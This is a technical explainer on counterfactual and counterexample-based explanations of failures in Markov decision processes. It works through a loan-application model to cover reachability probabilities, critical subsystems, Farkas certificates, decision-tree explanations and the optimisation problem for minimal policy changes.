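# Explaining failures of decision-making systems modelled as Markov decision processes by minimal changes

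## Markov decision processes, failures and counterfactual questions

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of a system that repeatedly chooses actions whose results are partly random. An MDP can describe a delivery robot that picks a corridor without knowing whether people will block it, or a customer going through a bank's loan procedure. Because the model assigns a probability to each result of every action, a computer can calculate how likely the system is to reach its goal or to end in a state its designers wanted to avoid.

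The technique for doing this is probabilistic model checking. *Probabilistic Model Checking* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2025) surveys about twenty-five years of its applications. Early users checked randomised algorithms and network protocols. Others used MDPs to find sequences of queries that reveal the PIN of a bank card, or to study how heat affects the reliability of multi-core chips. More recently, much of the work has moved to robots and other autonomous systems, where engineers often use the software to compute a controller that meets a formal requirement, rather than only to check a finished design.

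This kind of calculation produces a number, which gives little indication of what to change when the result is bad, and the model of a real process can have thousands of states. One way to explain the failure is to look for the smallest change that would have prevented it. This idea came from philosophy and was used in machine learning before it was applied to MDPs. Applying it to them takes some care, because an MDP has several quite different parts that could be changed and because every outcome depends partly on chance.

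### States, actions and policies

In *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy*, Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker (2021) define an MDP by a finite set S of states, including an initial state s₀; a finite set A of actions, with at least one available in each state; a transition function δ; and labels such as "goal" or "hazard" for states of interest. δ(s, a, s′) is the probability that the next state is s′ when the system takes action a in state s. For each action available in a state, these probabilities add up to 1 over all next states. "Markov" means that they depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier history. In their example, a robot moves over a grid of three by two squares. When it tries to go east from one of the squares, it succeeds with probability 0.6 and stays where it is with probability 0.4.

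A run (or path) is a possible history of the system, a sequence s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, s₂, … in which every step has nonzero probability.

An MDP leaves the choice of actions to a policy σ, where σ(s)(a) is the probability of choosing action a in state s. Policies are also called strategies or schedulers. A policy can depend on the whole history, but most of what follows concerns memoryless policies, which depend only on the current state. These are enough for many purposes, such as maximising the probability of reaching or avoiding a target, for which some memoryless policy that never randomises is optimal.

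Once a policy has fixed every choice, only chance remains. What is left is a Markov chain, whose transition probabilities are averages over the policy's actions:

δσ(s, s′) = Σₐ σ(s)(a) · δ(s, a, s′)

*Counterfactual Strategies for Markov Decision Processes* (Kobialka, Gerlach and colleagues, 2025) illustrates these ideas with a client who wants a loan, and this section uses the same example. The client chooses an action in some states, and the bank acts in the others. The model gives the bank only one action in each of its states, so chance alone determines what happens next. The last column of the table shows the policy of a client whom the paper describes as impatient.

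| State | What can happen | What this client does |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Apply: Application with 0.95, Error with 0.05. Consult: Consultation | Applies |
| Error | Consult: Consultation. Quit: Rejected | Consults with 0.2, quits with 0.8 |
| Consultation | Apply: Assisted application. Quit: Rejected | Quits |
| Application | Bank grants the loan with 0.5, asks for rework with 0.5 | |
| Assisted application | Bank grants the loan with 0.9, asks for rework with 0.1 | |
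| Rework | Resubmit: Resubmission. Quit: Rejected | Resubmits with 0.3, quits with 0.7 |
| Resubmission | Bank grants the loan with 0.8, rejects with 0.2 | |

A randomised policy makes more sense as a description of a type of client than of a single person. It means that seven in ten clients of that type who reach Rework give up.

### How likely is the failure?

The failure in this example is the state Rejected, which covers clients who walk away as well as those whom the bank turns down. The probability of a finite run in a Markov chain is the product of the probabilities of its steps. This client can fail in exactly four ways:

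| Run | Probability |
|---|---|
| Error, then quits | 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.04 |
| Error, Consultation, then quits | 0.05 × 0.2 × 1 = 0.01 |
| Application, Rework, then quits | 0.95 × 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.3325 |
| Application, Rework, Resubmission, then the bank rejects | 0.95 × 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.0285 |

The four probabilities add up to 0.411. This is the reachability probability of Rejected, the probability that a run starting in the initial state ever enters it. The third row contributes about four fifths of the total.

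Adding up runs works here because the model has no loops. The robot that may stay where it is has infinitely many ways of getting east, one for each number of failed attempts, so for models like that one needs another method. It is to write one equation per state. Let xₛ be the probability of ever reaching the target from state s. Then:

- xₛ = 1 if s is itself a target state;
- xₛ = 0 if no run leads from s to the target;
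- otherwise xₛ = Σ δσ(s, s′) · xₛ′, with the sum taken over all next states s′.

For the robot, the third line gives x = 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × x, so x = 1, which means the robot is certain to get there if it keeps trying. *A Direct Reduction from Stochastic Parity Games to Simple Stochastic Games* (2025) restates a standard theorem that these linear equations have exactly one solution once the second line has set the hopeless states to zero. Without the second line, the equation for a client with a granted loan, who stays in that state forever, would be x = x, which any number satisfies.

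For the loan one can solve the equations backwards from the end. From Resubmission the probability of rejection is 0.2. From Rework it is 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.76, and from Application half of that, 0.38. From Error it is 1, because this client either quits at once or consults and then quits. So from the start the probability is

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.5 × (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.2) = 0.411.

A specification is a formal requirement on such numbers. Kobialka and colleagues set a limit of 0.2 on the probability of rejection. Model checkers write this as P≤0.2 [F rejected], where F stands for "eventually". The impatient client's policy violates it by a wide margin. Engineers write more complex requirements in temporal logic, a language for statements about the order of events, such as "whenever the battery runs low, the robot later reaches a charger". To check such a requirement on a Markov chain, a model checker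 translates the formula into an automaton that tracks a run's progress towards meeting it. The probability of satisfying the formula then equals the probability of reaching a certain set of states in the combination of chain and automaton, as *Decentralized Planning Using Probabilistic Hyperproperties* (2025) explains.

In verification, the requirement must hold under every possible policy. The loan procedure fails this test because a client who always consults and then quits is rejected with probability 1. Synthesis needs only one policy that meets the requirement. A client who consults first, then applies and always resubmits fails with probability 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02, which is below the limit of 0.2. If even the best policy had given a probability above 0.2, no change in the client's behaviour could have met the requirement, and the bank would have had to change the procedure.

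The policy that achieves 0.02 is a poor explanation of the failure, though. It differs from the impatient client's policy in every state where the client has a choice, and most of those differences are not needed to get below 0.2. A client (or a bank that wants to keep its clients) would rather know the smallest change that would be enough.

### Counterfactual explanations, as first used for classifiers

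Philosophers have long analysed statements about what would have happened if things had been different, and David Lewis published an influential account in 1973. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, used such statements to explain automated decisions to the people they affect. In their example, which is also about a loan, the applicant learns that the bank refused because of an annual income of £30,000, and that an income of £45,000 would have brought an offer. This explanation gives the applicant something to aim for or contest, without describing the inner workings of a program that may have millions of parameters.

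The program here is a classifier, a function f that assigns each input x to a class. A counterfactual explanation is then the closest input that gets the desired class c:

minimise d(x, x′) over all x′, subject to f(x′) = c

Which change counts as minimal depends on the distance measure d. Wachter and colleagues borrowed the notion of a "closest possible world" from philosophy and acknowledged that there is no agreement on how to measure closeness. They therefore thought that several nearby alternatives would often help a person more than the single nearest one, which might require something the person cannot do.

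Later work added to the basic formula. Verma, Dickerson and Hines (2020), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning*, reviewed 39 papers and explained the usual criteria through an applicant named Alice. If an extra $10,000 of income would get Alice the mortgage, it is no use telling her to earn $50,000 more. She would rather change one thing than many. And advice to become ten years younger is worthless. Kobialka and colleagues take four criteria from this literature and give each a counterpart for policies:

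| Criterion | For a classifier | For the policy of an MDP |
|---|---|---|
| Validity | The new input gets the desired class | The new policy brings the probability of failure within the limit |
| Proximity | The new input is as close as possible to the old | The new policy is as close as possible to the old |
| Sparsity | As few features as possible change | As few of the policy's decisions as possible change |
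| Actionability | Only features that the person can influence change | Only actions under the user's control change |

Proximity and sparsity can conflict. One large change in a single state may have the same effect as slight changes in a dozen, and it is not obvious which is "smaller". The list of four is also incomplete. *Uncertainty Quantification as a Principled Foundation for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) treats validity, similarity and sparsity as fundamental and puts actionability in a second group with properties such as plausibility and robustness (the explanation should still hold after realistic changes to the data or the model). Verma and colleagues also discuss respect for known causal links, such as the fact that a person gets older while earning a new degree.

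Amgoud and Cooper (2026), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, prove that no counterfactual explanation method for classifiers can have all the desirable properties at once. They write nine properties as axioms and show that certain combinations are impossible. For example, no method can always find an explanation that consists only of new feature values that guarantee a different class whatever the other features are. Nearly all existing methods give a weaker explanation, a change that works for the case at hand.

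An example from their paper shows this weakness. On a freezing day, a classifier that suggests outings sends a friend who likes reading to the cinema and a friend who likes skiing to the mountains. For the first friend, "If she had liked skiing, it would have been the mountains" is therefore a correct counterfactual explanation. But on a mild day the classifier sends skiers to the cinema too, so the explanation holds for this friend on this day rather than in general. The same limit should apply to MDPs. A change that rescues one client's policy may not help a client who behaves differently elsewhere in the procedure. Making the impatient client resubmit more often helps because that client reaches Rework in nearly half of all runs. It would not help a client who always consults and then quits, because that client never reaches Rework.

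### What would have happened on this occasion?

Testing a counterfactual is easy with a classifier because we can change the input and run the program again. Wachter and colleagues therefore needed no causal knowledge about the world. Running an MDP again draws new random outcomes, so we must distinguish two questions that could be treated as the same for a classifier. The first is how often clients would fail under another policy. We can calculate this directly from the MDP using the equations above. The second is whether a particular client, who applied last Tuesday and heard that the application needed rework, would have got the loan at once with an adviser's help. This question concerns a single occasion, so to answer it we must define what it means for the client's luck to stay the same.

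Structural causal models (SCMs), developed by the computer scientist Judea Pearl, can express this. *Backtracking Counterfactuals* (von Kügelgen, Mohamed and Beckers, 2022) gives the standard definition. An SCM has variables V that the model explains, background variables U that it does not, and an equation for each variable in V that computes its value from its causes and its background variable. All the randomness comes from a probability distribution over U. The values of U determine everything else, so "the same luck" means the same values of U. An intervention, written do(X = x), replaces the equation for X with the constant x and leaves the other equations unchanged.

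*Patterns, predictions, and actions* (Hardt and Recht, 2021) gives a small example. Each morning a commuter picks one of two routes. With probability 1/2 it is a bad day and both routes are jammed. On a good day a route is clear unless there is an accident on it, and accidents happen on each route independently with probability 1/2. One morning the commuter takes route 1 and gets stuck. The counterfactual question is whether route 0 would have been clear that morning.

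The tempting answer is to intervene: set the route to 0 and compute the probability of a clear road. It takes a good day (1/2) and no accident on route 0 (1/2), so the result is 1/4. This is the right figure for someone about to leave the house. It ignores what this commuter has already learned, however, because the jam on route 1 is itself evidence about what sort of day it is. The counterfactual answer takes three steps:

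1. Infer the noise (abduction). Getting stuck on route 1 rules out a good day without an accident there. Three combinations remain, all equally likely: a good day with an accident on route 1, a bad day with one, and a bad day without one. The probability of a good day has dropped from 1/2 to 1/3.
2. Change the action. Set the route to 0, and leave the rest of the model as it is.
3. Predict. The road is clear if the day is good (now 1/3) and route 0 has no accident (still 1/2), which gives 1/6.

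The commuter therefore has less to regret than the figure of 1/4 suggested.

To apply the recipe to an MDP, one rewrites the MDP as an SCM. Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2026), in *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties*, use the equation Sₜ₊₁ = f(Sₜ, Aₜ, Uₜ), where the next state is a fixed function of the current state, the action and a noise term for that time step. From an observed step, they infer which values of Uₜ are possible, then ask where the system would have gone with the same Uₜ from another state or under another action. The result is called a counterfactual probability.

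The MDP fixes the transition probabilities but not the function f, and different functions can give different counterfactual answers. This affects every method that reasons about single runs. In the loan example, the bank grants an ordinary application with probability 0.5 and an assisted one with probability 0.9. Suppose it has just sent an ordinary application back for rework. The probability that it would have granted the loan at that step, had the application been assisted, depends on f.

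Suppose the noise is a number U, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, that represents the reviewer's strictness. If the reviewer grants ordinary applications when U is at most 0.5 and assisted ones when U is at most 0.9, then the rework request shows that U was above 0.5, and the counterfactual probability is (0.9 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.8. If separate, independent draws govern the two kinds of application, the request gives no information about the second draw, and the answer is 0.9. A third, stranger model keeps the first rule for ordinary applications but grants assisted ones when U is at least 0.1, and then the answer is 1. All three models reproduce the 0.5 and the 0.9. They could not be distinguished using any number of the bank's records, because no application is ever both assisted and unassisted. Researchers have usually chosen a model by assumption, most often the Gumbel-max model, which specifies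 a particular form of noise.

Pearl's recipe keeps the background conditions fixed and overrides one of the laws. Von Kügelgen and colleagues formalise the reverse, which philosophers call backtracking, where the laws stay in force and the background conditions must have been different. In their example X equals its own noise, Y is X plus noise, and Z is X plus Y plus noise, with observed values 1, 2 and 2. If an intervention forces Y to be 3, X stays at 1 and Z becomes 3. Under backtracking, the higher Y must have an earlier explanation. If Y's own noise rose, Z is again 3; if X rose to 2, Z is 4; and mixtures of the two changes give values in between. The right answer depends on which change in the background counts as smallest. Psychologists have found that people switch between the two readings according to context, so neither is simply what "would have" means. Explanations of failures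 use both. Replacing a client's decision overrides a law of the model, whereas asking which circumstances would have led an unchanged decision-maker to act differently is closer to backtracking.

### What can change

The example has already touched on most of the places where one might look for a minimal change. Researchers have developed separate methods for each:

- The policy, while the MDP stays as it is. Kobialka and colleagues compute the nearest policy within the limit by solving an optimisation problem. Deshmukh and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactual Explanation Policies in RL*, look for the least change to a trained policy that brings its average reward to a chosen level. In the loan example the client becomes more patient.
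- The actions of one observed run. Tsirtsis, De and Gomez Rodriguez (2021), in *Counterfactual Explanations in Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, use an SCM to find a few actions that would have led to a better outcome in the same circumstances. A client who made an error and gave up might learn that one more visit to an adviser would probably have been enough.
- The probabilities of the model, which is the subject of model repair. If the bank granted 80% of ordinary applications at once instead of 50%, even the impatient client would fail with probability of only 0.194. A form that nobody could fill in wrongly would not suffice, since the probability would still be 0.38.
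- The planning task itself. *Counterfactual Scenarios for Automated Planning* (2025) sets this option apart from changed policies and changed runs. The bank might, for instance, give every returned application a second review without waiting for the client to resubmit it. Quitting at Rework would then no longer be possible, and the probability of rejection would be 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.145.
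- The inputs or surroundings of a decision-maker whose policy stays fixed. If a classifier took the bank's decision on resubmitted applications, the question would again be the one that Wachter and colleagues asked, about the income at which the answer turns from no to yes.

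## Counterexamples: the smallest part of a model that shows the violation

An engineer usually wants to see where a failure comes from before looking for a change that would remove it. For systems without probabilities, model checkers have long supplied counterexamples to show this. If a robot must never enter a hazard, a single run in which it does so shows that the system violates the requirement, and the engineer can follow that run to the mistake.

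A requirement such as P≤0.2 [F rejected] allows up to one client in five to be rejected, so a single run that ends in rejection does not show a violation. Andrés, D'Argenio and van Rossum (2008), in *Significant Diagnostic Counterexamples in Probabilistic Model Checking*, therefore define a counterexample as a set of runs that all end in the failure and whose total probability exceeds the limit.

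### Sets of runs

The impatient client's most likely failing run, which ends with quitting at Rework, has probability 0.3325. This is above the limit of 0.2, so the run is a counterexample on its own. (A run is a route through the model, not one client's history, and about a third of impatient clients take this one.) If the limit were 0.4, a counterexample would need three of this client's four failing runs, with a total probability of 0.3325 + 0.04 + 0.0285 = 0.401. Adding runs in order of decreasing probability until the total exceeds the limit gives a counterexample with the fewest runs.

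Two variations need little extra work. When a requirement must hold under every policy, Andrés and colleagues take a policy that makes failure as likely as possible and collect runs from the resulting Markov chain. When a requirement sets a lower limit on the probability of success, they restate it as an upper limit on the probability of failure. For example, if a message must arrive with probability at least 0.99, a counterexample is a set of runs in which it does not arrive, with a total probability above 0.01.

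Loops make it harder to show a violation with a set of runs, as *A Counterexample Guided Abstraction-Refinement Framework for Markov Decision Processes* (Chadha and Viswanathan, 2008) shows with a very small chain. Suppose a robot repeats a manoeuvre until it damages itself, which happens with probability 0.01 at each attempt. The runs that end in damage have probabilities 0.01, 0.99 × 0.01, 0.99² × 0.01 and so on, and the first n add up to 1 − 0.99ⁿ. Refuting the requirement that the probability of damage be at most 0.99 takes 459 runs, which differ only in the number of harmless attempts. The robot also violates the requirement that this probability be below 1, because damage is certain in the long run, but no finite set of runs can show this, since 1 − 0.99ⁿ is less than 1 for every n.

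A long list of runs can also mislead. In an example from Andrés and colleagues, a chain goes left with probability 0.4 and right with probability 0.6. On both sides it loops for a while and then fails with certainty, and the limit on the probability of failure is 0.5. The left loop ends quickly, so its probability is concentrated in a few runs, the most likely of which has probability 0.2. The right loop usually takes many rounds, and no single run there has a probability above 0.006. The six most likely runs all go left, so an engineer who reads the list from the top would start repairs there. But no change on the left can bring the probability of failure below 0.6. The paper treats all runs that differ only inside loops as one item, which leaves two items with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4.

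### Critical subsystems

One can cut out the part of the model that produces the runs instead of listing them. Funke, Jantsch and Baier (2019), in *Farkas certificates and minimal witnesses for probabilistic reachability constraints*, keep some of the states and redirect every transition that leaves them to a sink, a state where nothing further happens. This cannot raise the probability of reaching the failure, so if that probability still exceeds the limit in the remaining part, it also does in the whole model. Such a part is called a critical or witnessing subsystem. For the robot with the risky manoeuvre, the damage state and a single state with a loop replace the infinite list of runs.

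For the impatient client and the limit of 0.2, the smallest critical subsystem keeps Start, Application and Rework, besides the failure state Rejected:

| State kept | Transitions kept | Redirected to the sink |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Application with 0.95 | 0.05 (Error) |
| Application | Rework with 0.5 | 0.5 (loan granted) |
| Rework | Rejected with 0.7 | 0.3 (Resubmission) |

The probability of rejection in this subsystem is still 0.3325. No smaller subsystem shows the violation, because without Application or Rework this client can fail only through Error, which has probability 0.05. The subsystem leaves out Error, Consultation and Resubmission, half of the six states the client can pass through before the outcome.

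The smallest counterexample depends on which client's behaviour is being checked. If the requirement must hold under every policy, Start and Consultation are enough to show the violation, since a client who consults and then quits fails with probability 1. This counterexample is smaller, but it does little to explain the impatient client, who applies straight away and rarely sees an adviser.

One can find the smallest critical subsystem of a Markov chain with a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each state s gets a variable kₛ, which is 1 if the subsystem keeps the state and 0 otherwise, and a variable xₛ between 0 and 1 for the probability of failure from there. With λ as the limit, the program is:

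minimise Σ kₛ, subject to

- x > λ in the initial state;
- xₛ ≤ kₛ for every state s;
- xₛ ≤ Σ δσ(s, s′) · xₛ′ for every state s other than the failure, with the sum taken over all next states s′.

The value of xₛ is 1 in the failure state and 0 in every state that cannot reach it. The second line also sets xₛ to 0 in every state left out of the subsystem, which has the same effect as sending the run to the sink. The third line is the equation for reachability probabilities with "≤" in place of "=", so xₛ can be lower than the true probability but cannot exceed it. For an MDP, additional 0-or-1 variables specify the action taken in each state.

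Solving this program can take a very long time. Funke and colleagues prove that deciding whether a critical subsystem with at most k states exists is NP-complete, even for Markov chains without loops, so no known algorithm solves it in polynomial time. If the chain is a tree, a fast method works from the leaves upwards and records, for each state, the highest probability that a given number of states below it can achieve. *Witnessing Subsystems for Probabilistic Systems with Low Tree Width* (Jantsch, Piribauer and Baier, 2021) proves that the problem stays NP-hard even for chains that are almost trees, consisting of a row of blocks with at most six states each and transitions only inside a block or to the next one.

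A subsystem is minimal in a weaker sense if nothing more can be removed without ending the violation, and such a subsystem is much easier to find than the smallest one. One removes states and transitions one at a time and keeps each removal if the rest still violates the limit. Chadha and Viswanathan point out that this takes only polynomial time, whereas the smallest counterexample is hard even to approximate. A subsystem that is minimal in the weaker sense need not be the smallest. With a limit of 0.03 on the impatient client's failures, the subsystem of Start, Application and Rework is minimal in this sense, because removing any of the three brings the probability to zero. The smallest subsystem is Start and Error, with a probability of 0.04. It has one state fewer but accounts for only about a tenth of the failures, so I would not call the smallest counterexample the best explanation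 here.

### What Farkas certificates add

A critical subsystem is no easier to check than the original claim, because one still has to compute its reachability probability and trust the software that does so. Funke and colleagues supply a certificate that anyone can check with simple arithmetic, named after Farkas' lemma, a result about systems of linear inequalities. For a Markov chain, the certificate is a list of numbers xₛ that satisfy the inequalities in the third line of the program above, with the number for the initial state exceeding the limit.

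For the impatient client, one such list has 0.2375 for Start, 0.25 for Application, 0.5 for Rework and 0 for the other states before the outcome. Checking it requires only three comparisons: 0.5 ≤ 0.7, 0.25 ≤ 0.5 × 0.5 and 0.2375 ≤ 0.95 × 0.25. Since 0.2375 is above 0.2, the client violates the limit. The check works even though none of these numbers is the true probability of failure from its state.

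The paper's main theorem states that the states with nonzero entries in a certificate always form a witnessing subsystem, and that every witnessing subsystem contains all the states with nonzero entries in some certificate. The smallest subsystem therefore corresponds to the certificate with the most zeros. If some policy of an MDP violates the limit, the certificate instead has one number for each state-action pair, so it also identifies the actions that lead to the violation.

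This connection gives a faster approximate method. It first solves a linear program without the whole-number variables, minimizing the sum of the entries. It then solves the program again, weighting each entry by the reciprocal of its previous value, so that small entries tend to drop to zero. In tests on two network protocols, one with 15,875 states, the exact program reached the 30-minute time limit in almost every case. The approximate method finished, and its running time did not depend on the limit λ, but the subsystems it finds may not be the smallest.

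### Counterexamples in the language of the model

Even a smallest subsystem can have hundreds of states. Engineers write models as commands in a language such as that of the model checker PRISM, rather than state by state. A command has a condition and a list of possible updates with their probabilities, for example "if it is time to flip the coin, set it to 0 or 1 with probability 0.5 each". A few dozen commands can generate a model with tens of thousands of states.

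Wimmer, Jansen and colleagues (2015), in *High-Level Counterexamples for Probabilistic Automata*, look for the smallest set of commands that violates the limit by itself. They use a program like the one above, with a 0-or-1 variable for each command instead of each state. A transition contributes to the probability of failure only if the set includes all the commands that generate it. This problem is also NP-complete. They then use the same technique to delete unnecessary updates and variable values.

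The reduction varies a great deal. In a wireless network model with 96,419 states, the smallest set had 8 of the 78 commands, although only 14 of the 78 were relevant to the requirement. In a model of a protocol for sharing a data channel, it had 32 of the 34 commands. Those 32 commands are still easier to read than the model's smallest critical subsystem, which has 540 states.

To show how such a set helps with debugging, Wimmer and colleagues planted a bug in a protocol where two processes flip coins to agree on a decision. The processes lower a shared counter when a coin shows 0 and raise it when a coin shows 1. The bug was a biased coin that shows 0 with probability 0.8, which raised the probability that the protocol ends with all coins at 0 from 0.5556 to 0.9999. With a limit of 0.5 on this probability, the smallest set left out the command that raises the counter, so the violation can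 occur without the counter ever going up. Wimmer and colleagues take this as a hint that the coin is at fault, but the hint is rather indirect. The protocol also exceeds the limit with a fair coin, so fixing the coin would not have met the requirement.

### Small decision trees

Brázdil, Chatterjee and colleagues (2015), in *Counterexample Explanation by Learning Small Strategies in Markov Decision Processes*, explain the decisions that lead to the failure, rather than the part of the model where it happens. They start from a policy that reaches the failure with nearly the highest possible probability. A full table of such a policy may have many thousands of rows, most of them for states that hardly matter. The importance of a state s measures how much it matters:

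Imp(s) = probability that a run visits s, given that it reaches the failure

For the impatient client, this gives Rework an importance of 0.361 / 0.411, or about 0.88. Consultation has an importance of 0.01 / 0.411, or about 0.02, so an explanation of this client's failure could leave out the decision made there.

The method estimates importance from 10,000 simulated runs that reach the failure. Each training example pairs a state with an available action, and is labelled "good" if the policy allows that action and "bad" if not. An example appears once for each simulated run that passed through its state. A standard learning algorithm builds a decision tree from these examples by repeatedly choosing the question, about the model's variables or the action, that best separates good examples from bad ones. Finally, the method merges small branches as long as the policy described by the tree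 stays within about 1% of the best possible probability.

The following table gives the sizes for policies that a simulation-based algorithm computed. A binary decision diagram is an older compact format that stores every decision exactly.

| Model | States | Rows in the policy's table | Nodes in the decision diagram | Nodes in the tree | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FireWire network | 481,136 | 766 | 4,763 | 1 | 0.000% |
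| Investor | 35,893 | 21,931 | 2,780 | 35 | 0.836% |
| Mutual exclusion | 1,773,664 | 1,887 | 619 | 17 | 0.000% |
| Mutual exclusion, large | about 10¹³ | 1,894 | 646 | 19 | 0.692% |
| Choice of network addresses | 89,586 | 1,630 | 905 | 7 | 0.235% |

The large mutual exclusion model does not fit into a computer's memory, yet its tree fits on a page. The FireWire tree has a single node because every available action is good: the network reaches its target whatever its components do. (The target there is a desired configuration, and in the investor model it is a profitable trade, so only the other models concern failures.)

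Learning only from runs that reach the target seems to matter more than exactly how visited states are weighted. For the smaller mutual exclusion model, the tree grew from 17 nodes to 33 when the examples came from all runs, but only to 19 when they still came only from successful runs and each visited state counted once. For the large model, this second change shrank the tree from 19 nodes to 17.

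Brázdil and colleagues use two of the trees to explain bugs. In the protocol by which devices choose their own network addresses, two devices can end up with the same address if they detect the conflict too late. In the mutual exclusion protocol, two users must never access two resources at the same time. The tree shows that user 1 should request resource 1, that user 2 should request resource 2, and that the scheduler's response to user 1 is suspect. The source code confirms that this response sometimes grants access when it should not. The faulty step occurs before the violation, so an engineer who looked only at the last action of a failing run would have missed it. Brázdil and colleagues knew the method well, and they did not test whether other engineers would find the bugs as easily.

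### From the source of a failure to a repair

A counterexample narrows the search for a repair. The part of the model it keeps is sufficient for the violation whatever happens in the rest, so any repair must change at least one element of that part, as Wimmer and colleagues note for commands. For the impatient client, that means a change at Start, Application or Rework. The client might consult an adviser first or give up less often, or the bank might grant more applications immediately. The counterexample gives no reason to prefer one of these changes over the others.

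The counterexample also doesn't show how large the change must be. Suppose the client quits at Rework with probability 0.42 instead of 0.7. The run in the counterexample then has probability 0.95 × 0.5 × 0.42 = 0.1995, just within the limit. But the client's total probability of rejection is still 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.5 × (0.42 + 0.58 × 0.2), or about 0.305. The difference comes from clients the smallest subsystem leaves out: those who make an error at the start and those who resubmit and are turned down.

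## The smallest change to a policy

To find out how far the impatient client's behaviour has to change, one has to search over complete policies and compute the probability of rejection for each with the whole model. Kobialka and colleagues treat this as an optimisation problem. Given an MDP, a policy σ and a limit λ on the probability of failure that σ exceeds, they call a policy σ* a counterfactual strategy if

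- σ* reaches the failure with probability at most λ, and
- no other policy within the limit is closer to σ under the chosen distance measure.

Several policies may tie for closest. A relaxed version accepts any policy that meets the limit and is within distance ε of the original. It takes less computation because a solver can stop at the first such policy it finds.

### Three ways to measure the change

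Within one state, Kobialka and colleagues measure the change by the total variation distance between the old and new probabilities of the actions:

Δₛ = ½ Σₐ |σ(s)(a) − σ′(s)(a)|

Δₛ is the amount of probability that moves from some actions to others, and it lies between 0 and 1. If the client quits at Rework with probability 0.14 instead of 0.7 and resubmits with probability 0.86 instead of 0.3, both probabilities change by 0.56. The factor ½ makes this shift count once instead of twice, so Δₛ is 0.56.

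There are three ways to combine these numbers into a distance between whole policies:

| Measure | Definition | What it favours |
|---|---|---|
| d₀ | Number of states where Δₛ is above 0 | Changing few decisions, however drastically |
| d₁ | Average of Δₛ over the states | A small total change, in one state or in many |
| d∞ | Largest Δₛ in any state | Moderate changes in many states over one large change |

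For the loan, suppose that only the decision at Rework changes and that the client quits there with probability q. The probability of rejection is then

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.5 × (q + (1 − q) × 0.2) = 0.145 + 0.38q,

which is at most 0.2 if q is at most 0.055 / 0.38, or about 0.145. A client who used to quit seven times in ten may now quit only about once in seven. Kobialka and colleagues give the rounded value 0.14, which brings the probability of rejection to 0.198. They report distances of 1 under d₀, 0.14 under d₁ and 0.56 under d∞. The figure of 0.14 for d₁ is the average over the four states in which the client has a choice. Their formal definition divides by the number of all states, which is nine here and would give 0.06.

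Changing the policy at any other single state would not be enough. A client who consults first but still quits afterwards always fails, and changes at Error or Consultation alone affect only the 5% of clients who make a mistake in the form. Under d₀, a client who never quits at Rework is as close to the original as one who quits there with probability 0.145, because d₀ ignores the size of a change. Under d₁, the smallest change is to quit at Rework with probability exactly 0.145, since a given amount of change lowers the probability of rejection far more at Rework than elsewhere.

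The closest policy under d∞ is different. Once the client has made a large change at Rework, changes up to the same size in other states don't increase the distance, so the closest policy includes them too. Kobialka and colleagues note that no policy whose largest change is below 0.51 meets the limit. The last column below shows the policy that meets it with a largest change of 0.51.

| | Impatient client | Change at Rework only | Closest under d∞ |
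|---|---|---|---|
| Applies at Start | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Consults after an error | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.71 |
| Applies after a consultation | 0 | 0 | 0.51 |
| Resubmits at Rework | 0.3 | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| Probability of rejection | 0.411 | 0.198 | 0.200 |
| d₀ | | 1 | 3 |
| d₁ (four states) | | 0.14 | 0.38 |
| d∞ | | 0.56 | 0.51 |

The policy in the last column reduces the largest change by 0.05 but changes two more decisions, and few clients would find that advice simpler. Kobialka and colleagues argue that only the three measures together give an accurate picture, and they minimise a weighted sum of them, with all three weights set to 1 in their experiments. Since d₁ and d∞ cannot exceed 1, while each additional changed state adds 1 to d₀, the number of changed states largely decides the result in a big model. The method then tends to recommend drastic changes in a few states.

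None of the measures depends on how often a run visits a state. The impatient client reaches Rework in 47.5% of runs and Error in 5%, but a change of 0.5 counts the same in either state.

Choosing between a few large changes and many small ones can greatly affect a policy's value. Peng (2026), in *Bellman-Certified Rounding for Sparse Policy Deployment in MDPs*, studies systems whose operators can change the decision in only k states and must replace it completely in each. Peng's example has one target state that gives a reward at every step and many states without reward, which the original policy never leaves. A new policy can send the system to the target with certainty from half of the states without reward, or with probability ½ at each step from all of them. Both policies are equally far from the original under d₁. If the reward is 1 and counts for 5% less with each step of delay, Peng's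 formula gives an average value of 9.5 for the first policy and about 18.1 for the second. The second does better because the system reaches the target from every state in two steps on average, whereas under the first it never leaves the unchanged half.

Peng therefore starts from the best spread-out policy and rounds it. The method repeatedly picks two partly changed states, tries moving as much of the change as possible from one to the other in each direction, and keeps the result with the better return. In tests, this needed a median of six evaluations of the return, against 26 for a greedy search, and the policies were about equally good. Peng maximises a reward for a given number of changes, whereas a counterfactual strategy minimises the changes for a given limit. A similar rounding step might still be useful for finding counterfactual strategies.

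### The optimisation problem

To compute a counterfactual strategy, Kobialka and colleagues introduce a variable pₛₐ for the new probability of action a in state s, and a variable xₛ for the probability of failure from s under the new policy. Further variables hold the distances. The program minimises

r₀ · D₀ + r₁ · D₁ + r∞ · D∞

where r₀, r₁ and r∞ are the chosen weights, subject to these constraints:

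| Constraint | Purpose |
|---|---|
| 0 ≤ pₛₐ ≤ 1 and Σₐ pₛₐ = 1 in every state | The new policy is a valid policy |
| xₛ = 1 in the failure state, and xₛ = 0 where no action can ever lead to it | Fixes the ends of the calculation |
| xₛ = Σₐ Σₛ′ pₛₐ · δ(s, a, s′) · xₛ′ in all other states | Computes the probability of failure |
| xₛ ≤ λ in the initial state | The new policy meets the limit |
| Δₛ = ½ Σₐ \|σ(s)(a) − pₛₐ\| | Measures the change in each state |
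| Δₛ ≤ iₛ, where iₛ is 0 or 1, and D₀ = Σ iₛ | Counts the changed states |
| D₁ = average of all Δₛ | Gives the average change |
| Δₛ ≤ D∞ in every state | Gives the largest change |

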